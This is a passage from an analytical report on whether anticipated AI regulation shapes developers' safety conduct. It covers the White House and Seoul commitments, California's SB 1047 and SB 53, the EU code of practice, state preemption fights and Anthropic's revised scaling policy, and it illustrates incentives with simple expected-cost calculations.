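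The table shows the size of each effect in the working paper relative to the control group. The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), reports the same trade-off between ethical concern and use of AI. On average, managers planned to use AI in about 3.4 business processes in the following year.

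| What managers read about | Importance of safety | Planned use of AI | AI budget moved to strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general AI bill | Higher | About 16% lower | 3 points |
| Rules from their industry's agency | Higher | Lower, but not significantly | 2.2 points |
| Existing tort, labour and civil rights law | Higher | Lower, by slightly more than for the bill | 2.7 points |
| California's data privacy law | Higher | Lower | No effect |

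The result for existing law is surprising because injured people could already sue these companies, so the text should not have changed the plans of anyone who knew that. Lee and colleagues suspected that managers seldom thought about existing law. The bill may have worked partly the same way, by drawing attention to legal risk in general. A frontier developer has lawyers and lobbyists who follow every bill, so news of one would probably change its plans less. In the experiment, too, the fall in planned AI use came mainly from companies with revenue below $10 million.

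The agency texts also described very different rules. Health care managers read that their regulator wanted to examine AI products before they went on sale, while transport managers read that theirs wanted to remove barriers to innovation. The small average effect therefore doesn't show that managers would ignore a strict agency rule.

The experiment also leaves out the most important uncertainty about a regulatory threat, which is whether the rule will become law. The text about the bill gave 2020 as the year it would take effect, but Congress had not passed it, and Brookings described it as still under debate after sponsors reintroduced it in 2022. The results therefore show how managers respond to a rule they think is coming soon, but not how much weaker their response would be if they gave the rule a one in five chance of passing.

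The managers also reported only what they intended to do, in a survey that took about seven minutes on average, and a shop that uses less AI is not making the same sacrifice as a developer that holds back a model. The experiment does suggest that expected rules could affect developers indirectly, by reducing their sales before any rule applies to them, because managers who read about regulation planned to spend less on AI software from outside vendors.

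### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and develop AI to help solve major social problems.

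According to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, companies intended the commitments to last only until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that the administration was preparing an executive order and said it would pursue legislation with both parties. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* still called it an open question when federal rules would replace the commitments. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023, but Congress passed no comparable law.

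A company that expected rules could have signed the voluntary commitments either to shape those rules or to prevent them, and the commitments themselves are compatible with both motives. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the commitments would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws, which fits the first motive. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, a commentary published at the time, suggested that guidelines followed in good faith could ease the pressure for top-down control, which fits the second.

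The commitments also demanded little of the companies that signed them. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies did not have to change existing products. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable. Some of the promises were already normal practice, since many established companies paid independent testers and published research on their models' risks, according to *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*.

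### How well companies kept them

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers, working separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

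The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the first group of signatories did much better than the second.

| Signatories | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

Signing early does not seem to explain the 24-point gap. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's businesses fitted the commitments better. Inflection's result supports this reading, because the company signed in July 2023 but scored only 36.7 percent, below the second group's average. The other six early signatories averaged 74.4 percent, and they were the only companies in the study that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models.

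Some of the commitments made little sense for the second group. A company that mostly uses other people's models has few weights to protect. However, companies that made no audio or image models automatically got the points for labelling AI-generated content, which inflated those scores.

One would expect this gap if companies were responding to the threat of frontier regulation, because the first group had the most to fear from it. But those companies also had the best-known products, and probably the most safety researchers and the most to publish. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed any company's conduct, because they had no scores from before July 2023 or for similar companies that never signed.

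The individual questions reveal more about motives than the averages do. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a model. Only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements of August 2024. At least ten companies got no points for protecting model weights. (The study's text gives Palantir no points for this either, while its detailed score table gives it all three, which explains why the study reports averages of both 17 and 23 percent for this commitment.)

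A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because only one of the eight required companies to publish reports, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Yet other companies published enough about theirs to earn points, so secrecy alone probably doesn't explain so many zeros. Companies could also earn points without being thorough. Meta's partnerships with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

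### Seoul and the spread of safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. The promise was more demanding than anything in the White House text. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to say what level of risk from a model would be intolerable and how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

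That last promise would burden a developer heavily if it ever applied. But each company set its own threshold, with government input only "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it. A company could therefore choose a threshold it did not expect to reach for years.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* asked leading developers to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". In February 2025, Wildeford named eight companies with safety policies or commitments. The summit gave companies without a framework a public deadline, so it may have influenced them more than it influenced the three that already had one.

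The threat of a law does not fully explain why the companies signed. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and no legislature governed all of them. SB 1047, then before California's legislature, threatened some of the American companies but probably mattered little to Naver. All of the signatories could gain something from appearing with two governments at an international summit, and a company that refused would have attracted attention.

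The companies also reaffirmed a list of "current best practices" that closely matches the eight White House commitments. So ten months after the first group signed, the industry was already describing those practices as normal. If a later law required red-teaming, it would be wrong to credit that law with all the red-teaming that followed.

### Preparing for California's law

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it at least once a year. They must publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, according to Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025). Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

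While the legislature was still considering SB 53, Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* observed that most frontier companies were already doing some version of what the bill would require. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, saying that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and would have preferred a federal law. Its own policy was already two years old, so the bill would cost it little and would stop less careful rivals from saving money by publishing nothing. DuPont had a similar interest in a stricter CFC treaty. But a company sincerely worried about catastrophic risk would also have endorsed the bill.

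On December 19, 2025, 13 days before California's AI safety law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans. Anthropic said much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years.

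The new document changed the legal status of these practices more than the practices themselves. Anthropic risked its reputation if it broke a promise in its voluntary policy. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Members of the public can't sue, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. A fine of that size is small for a frontier developer, but writing down its existing practices also took little effort.

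Anthropic argued that SB 53 would keep companies from quietly abandoning these practices as models became more capable or competition grew. If so, the law's main effect may come later, when companies would otherwise have dropped the practices, and comparing conduct before and after January 2026 could not show that effect right away.

Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. This lets the company make more ambitious promises without risking a fine for missing them, and weaken those promises without necessarily changing the document that California enforces. An expected law can therefore lead a developer to separate the commitments it is sure it can keep from those it wants to remain free to revise.

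By December, the law had passed and its effective date was set. Anthropic's preparation is good evidence that a company will get ready for a rule it knows is coming, but it shows little about how the company would respond to a bill that might fail. Anthropic's conduct before September 2025 is more relevant to that question, and its main safety policy dates from before California's legislature took up either bill.

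### Who signed the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models from August 2, 2025. On July 10, the European Commission had released a voluntary code of practice that explained how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The European Commission made signing the code attractive. According to its *General FAQ*, signatories could rely on the code to demonstrate compliance once officials had approved it. A company that refused to sign would have to prove compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code point by point, and might face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

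Companies signed the code to make complying with the AI Act easier, and they gave up little in return. The Commission promised to treat companies that needed time to carry out the code as acting in good faith, and any company could withdraw at any time. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, restraint this easy to reverse would not reassure anyone enough to prevent a law, but the AI Act had already passed.

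Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta still had to obey the Act, so its refusal shows that it disliked this way of complying, not that it planned to break the law. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the list.

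Comparing the three sets of promises shows how companies responded as the legal consequences grew.

| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| Zhipu | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

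Meta accepted two sets of unenforceable promises and rejected the one that regulators would use to judge its compliance with a law, as sceptics of voluntary measures would predict. The five companies in the first row fit that view less well, although less scrutiny and smaller fines gave them a selfish reason to sign. xAI's partial signature suggests that the disputed parts of the code were those on transparency and copyright. The safety part may have asked for little that xAI had not already promised in Seoul.

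The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, but companies that refused faced only extra paperwork and scrutiny under a law that applied to every provider, whether or not it signed.

### Telling the explanations apart

A developer might publish a safety framework because it expects a law. It might also want the public's trust, need to satisfy business customers, or fear losing researchers to rivals, or its leaders might be afraid of what they are building. Several of these pressures grew together after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as lawmakers, journalists and customers began to pay more attention to AI, so the timing of companies' safety promises fits every explanation.

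The kind of measure a company chooses is better evidence of its motives. A company that cares mainly about customers should do what helps it sell. The scores for the White House commitments partly fit this, since every company reported capabilities and few reported safety tests. A company that cares about its reputation should favour measures the public can see, but so should one that wants to forestall a law, as the drug makers did when they held down their list prices. These two motives are therefore hard to separate. A company that is sincerely concerned about harm should also adopt expensive safeguards that nobody outside it would notice. Public documents are unlikely to show those, but a lawsuit or an inspection might.

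If staff pressure matters, companies' promises should follow resignations and internal protests more closely than they follow bills. Internal records could show whether they do, and whether executives approved a safeguard before or after their lobbyists warned them about a law.

Laws that exempt smaller companies offer another test. Suppose the developers that a bill would cover raise their safety scores from 50 to 70 while it is pending, and similar developers just below its size limit raise theirs from 50 to 65. Customers, reputation and staff would have affected both groups, so the bill would account for only about 5 of the 20 points. Nobody has published such a comparison for SB 53, and with so few frontier developers, one unusual company could change the result.

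The clearest evidence of a bill's influence would come from a sudden change in its chances of passing while everything else stayed the same. If developers cut back their safety work within weeks of the bill's failure, the threat of it had probably motivated much of that work, whereas if they kept it up, they probably had reasons other than that bill. A governor's veto comes close to such a test, because it can remove the threat in a day without changing what customers want or what a company's researchers believe.

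## How vetoes, revocations and preemption fights change the threat

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and less than four months later President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Neither decision ended the threat of regulation, because companies still have to judge whether another bill will follow a veto. Developers would therefore not necessarily have cut back their safety work soon afterwards, even if the prospect of regulation had been the main thing restraining them.

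### What a veto tells a company

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a governor opposes every frontier AI law and a 60 percent chance that he would accept the right one. It expects an opponent to veto any bill and an open-minded governor to veto half of them. If there is a veto, it gives a later law a 10 percent chance under the opponent and an 80 percent chance under the open-minded governor. Before the governor decides, the chance of a law is the chance that he signs this bill plus the chance of a later law under either kind of governor:

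Chance of a law before the decision = 0.30 + (0.40 × 0.1) + (0.30 × 0.8) = 58%

A veto rules out the 0.30 for a signature and leaves 0.28 out of the remaining 0.70:

Chance of a law after a veto = 0.28 / 0.70 = 40%

The veto therefore removes a little under a third of the threat, but the governor's explanation can restore it. If an open-minded governor is three times as likely as an opponent to promise another law while vetoing this one, the promise raises the developer's estimate back up to about 58 percent.

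Newsom (2024) made such a promise in his veto message. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that it would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, while applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of large ones.

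A veto can also change what companies expect the next law to contain. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and let the attorney general hold them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A developer that took the veto as a sign of a milder law to come would have been right, since SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure.

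### Why repeated reversals reward waiting

A company that prepares early for a rule risks wasting the money. Suppose preparation costs $10 million if the company starts now and $14 million if it waits for the final details and has to rush. If lawmakers drop the rule, a company that waited pays nothing. Starting now is cheaper on average only if the rule has a better than 10/14, or about 71 percent, chance of surviving.

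A company that puts the chance at 90 percent will start, since waiting would cost it $12.6 million on average. If a postponement and proposed amendments then lower its estimate to 60 percent, waiting would cost only $8.4 million on average, so the company would stop work.

Unless the company expects a fast takeoff, its reduced confidence that the rule will survive weakens the threat more than the delay does. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a 16-month delay lowers the present cost of a future penalty by about 12 percent, while the drop in the rule's chance of surviving lowers it by a third.

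Reversals also affect how companies treat the next rule, because the company that prepared early has lost $10 million and seen slower rivals lose nothing.

Some preparation keeps its value whatever lawmakers do. If the company could recover $6 million of its spending after the rule was dropped, perhaps because customers wanted some of the same work, starting early would be expected to save money whenever the rule had more than a 50 percent chance of taking effect. Reversals should therefore most discourage work that is useful only under one law.

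### Washington against the states

From 2025 onwards, the federal government mostly tried to weaken the threat of AI regulation, while several states strengthened it.

| Date | Event | Likely effect on the threat |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Lower, but with another bill likely |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Lower at the federal level |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws | Higher in the states |
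| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Higher |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Lower in the states |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress to preempt state laws | Lower if Congress agrees |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI Act before it takes effect | Lower |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposes a policy statement on preemption | Lower if courts accept it |
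| November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Higher |

Biden's order rested on presidential authority, so his successor could end it without Congress's approval. Trump called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that had expected federal rules to follow from Biden's order then had good reason to expect none for several years. It also had reason to give less weight to any rule that a later president could withdraw, including Trump's own.

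A freeze on state laws would have been harder to undo. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their 2025 budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. After that vote, companies could not count on Congress to block state laws.

Trump then tried to weaken those laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also told the commerce secretary to list "onerous" laws, and made states with listed laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Agencies had to consider giving certain grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while receiving the money. Such an agreement would not repeal a state's law, but it would leave companies with little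 reason to fear it.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The government was also slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but in May National Law Review reported that the list of onerous laws and two other planned steps had stalled.

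Direct political pressure worked faster. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have made the largest frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But in June Fiefia won 69.5 percent of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

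On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page, non-binding framework asking Congress to preempt state laws it considered too burdensome. The White House argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to penalise developers when other people used their products unlawfully. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* notes that states would keep their general laws on fraud and protecting children and consumers.

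On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on the draft. Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks earlier. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

Even the Trump administration did not consistently oppose regulation. After Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in spring 2026, officials considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to drug approval. Trump signed a much weaker cybersecurity order in early June. Developers could see from this that a sufficiently alarming model might quickly bring back federal rules.

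### Laws that changed before they took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he urged lawmakers to amend it. In August 2025, lawmakers postponed its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and on May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original act would therefore never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) noted.

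Under Colorado's SB 189, companies no longer have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, run a risk management programme or assess their systems every year, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). They must still tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. People who lose out can ask for a human review, but only where commercially reasonable. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing the law.

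Colorado replaced its AI act amid federal pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). However, Polis had wanted a simpler law since 2024, so the lawsuit may only have hastened a change that was already likely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's challenge might also delay the replacement.

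After the first postponement, the lawyers Gordon and Argento suggested in *Lawmakers Tee Up Colorado AI Act for Scaling Back* that employers consider a "wait-and-see" approach before taking significant steps to comply. For those who wanted to act, they recommended listing the AI tools already in use, checking new tools before adopting them and considering how to be open about AI. These steps are useful under almost any AI law, and even without one. An employer that followed the advice avoided paying for annual assessments that Colorado never required, and would probably follow similar advice next time.

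Advice to wait is only indirect evidence of what employers did. Reed Smith reported that businesses were struggling to implement the act despite nearly two years' notice, so some may have been unprepared because compliance was difficult, regardless of whether they expected the law to take effect.

European companies faced a similar choice after November 19, 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses as part of a package of changes to EU digital laws. For much of the next eight months, they had to either prepare for the original August 2026 start date or bet on the delay. Supporters wanted to reduce the burden on smaller businesses, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites scholars who feared that compliance costs would slow innovation. The delay became law on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those duties would have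 started. It gave stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, another 16 months.

Although some deadlines moved, the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system kept its date of August 2, 2026, according to Ethisphere, a compliance services firm. The duties on general-purpose models had already applied for a year.

Ethisphere also surveyed 134 organisations, most of them large and multinational, in June and July 2026 about their use of AI in ethics and compliance work. Although 85 percent had a written AI policy, only 15 percent required staff to document AI-assisted work, and only 11 percent felt "very prepared" to answer questions about it from a regulator, auditor or board member. Two percent named regulatory uncertainty as the obstacle to responsible adoption, while more worried about errors and about exposing confidential data. This is some evidence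 that the postponement isn't to blame for poor preparation, but the question was about adopting AI, not complying with a law.

Customers can also keep up the pressure after lawmakers ease it. In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, Sharma expects that business customers will be the first to ask many companies outside Europe serious questions about the AI Act. A supplier that stopped preparing in 2026 might lose a contract long before it violated the law.

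There is good evidence that lawyers recommended delay and that delay saved money, but no direct measure of how much compliance work companies put off. Most of the affected companies use AI or sell it for ordinary business purposes. Frontier developers have far more lawyers, and their hardest choices concern models that were not the main target of Colorado's act or the EU's high-risk rules.

### The states and the November 2026 elections

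State lawmakers kept legislating on AI throughout the federal campaign against them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and new California rules on automated decisions take effect in January 2027. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, had asked him to veto. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 percent, became law.

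Having many legislatures makes the threat harder to remove. If ten states each had a 20 percent chance of passing a strict frontier law, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. One such law could change how a developer tests a model it sells everywhere. But the outcomes are not independent, since a federal statute or a determined White House could affect all ten states at once.

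The elections of November 3, 2026, strengthened the states' position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

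The results also affected the main federal bill. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that the industry would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

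Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after the elections, Trahan released an outline that replaced this ban with floor preemption, under which a federal minimum displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones, such as tougher audit requirements, in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

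A federal law remains unlikely soon. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) adds that Democrats themselves disagree about licensing, liability and taxes, and that attention will soon turn to the 2028 presidential election.

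*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on December 1, 2026, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

Democrats can hold hearings without Trump's signature. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and from January 2027 they can back such requests with subpoenas. Such requests are much like the legislative threats Halfteck studied, since they are fast and Congress doesn't vote on the rule itself. Hearings could also make it easier to campaign for a law by showing the public what happens inside the companies. So far, the elections have raised the chance of state laws and uncomfortable testimony much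 more than the chance of a federal statute.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Developers kept up safety work when the threat of regulation weakened in late 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards to stop its AI from helping with chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, eight months after the veto of SB 1047 and four months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. But Newsom had promised another bill, so developers might still have been responding to the prospect of regulation.

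The clearest retreat came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. The new version drops that pledge and turns stronger protection against model theft by governments into a recommendation to the whole industry.

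Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of problems. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. It also faced "an anti-regulatory political climate", and the safeguards its old policy would have required for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for a model was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

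Anthropic said it had hoped in 2023 that governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards by the time its models became this capable. It wanted rules that would also bind its rivals, unlike a developer that makes a pledge to forestall a law. As those rules became less likely, its pledge put it at a greater competitive disadvantage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would cost a developer $2 billion if a law made its rivals pause too, and $20 billion if they kept developing. If the developer thinks such a law has a 50 percent chance of passing, the expected cost of a pause is $11 billion. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the expected cost rises to $18.2 billion.

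Stronger competition has the same effect. If the chance of a law stays at 50 percent but the cost of pausing alone rises to $35 billion, the expected cost rises to $18.5 billion. Anthropic's representatives repeatedly mentioned competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited both "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The two explanations are hard to separate because a law that bound every developer would have made competition a much smaller problem.

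A purely political explanation does not fit the timing well. Federal regulation had looked unlikely since January 2025, but Anthropic kept the pledge for another 13 months. Meanwhile, the threat of state regulation had grown, and SB 53 had taken effect less than eight weeks before the revision. However, no law in force or expected would have forced Anthropic's rivals to pause. The state rules were much milder than the pledge, so the growing threat of them gave Anthropic little reason to keep it.

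The old policy also had a fault unrelated to politics. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model dangerous would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to do so. Removing the pledge made it easier for the company to be honest about risk, but also to release a risky model.

It is unclear how much restraint was lost. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever have paused. Others had taken the pledge more seriously. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's promises could be trusted.

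If that view spreads, voluntary restraint will do less to forestall laws, because lawmakers will have less reason to accept promises instead of statutes. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has done some of this by supporting SB 53 and giving millions to a nonprofit linked to advocates of stricter rules.

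### Whether many state laws help or hinder planning

Companies object that the threat of state regulation makes it hard to plan. In a survey described by HR Dive, the US Chamber of Commerce found that 65 percent of small businesses worried about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 percentage points from 2024. At the December debate, Schruers pointed out that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others limit the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

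CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. Schruers's example of age checks is more convincing. A company can usually deal with different standards by following the strictest, but that doesn't work if one state requires what another forbids.

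Frontier developers have less reason to complain than small businesses. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Fiefia's bill in Utah and the FRONTIER Act use the same computing threshold as New York's law, and no small business trains models that reach it.

Opponents of preemption reply that the threat of regulation matters only if states can act on it. Fiefia said of the proposed freeze that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", since states could not respond to new risks in the meantime. His objection fits the logic of forestalling, because developers have no stricter law to forestall if federal law stops states from going further and Congress is unlikely to revisit the subject. They then need only meet the federal standard. Under floor preemption, which lets states exceed a federal minimum, careless conduct by the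 industry could still lead California or New York to pass a tougher law.

But uncertainty can also delay safety work. A company that gives a rule a 60 percent chance of surviving may put off work it would have started had it been sure of the rule, as employers had reason to do in Colorado. A federal law with a fixed date and regular audits could therefore lead to more preparation than a dozen state bills that might fail, even if it barred the states from going further. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposed this kind of trade, although its audit requirements would have expired after three years along with the freeze. The White House's March framework offered much less in exchange for preemption, because it relied on existing agencies and would have created no new AI regulator.

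## How developers who expect rapid progress behaved in 2026

In theory, a developer that expects AI to take over AI research soon has little reason to fear a fine in 2030. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was telling investors that a sharp acceleration in AI progress might be close, and OpenAI was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Their conduct in the second half of the year is therefore a test of whether such developers still respond to expected rules. The test is rough because accidents, government investigations and preparations to sell shares all came within a few months of one another.

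### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company must file with US securities regulators before first selling shares to the public. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, or 28 percent. SpaceX, a rival, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks.

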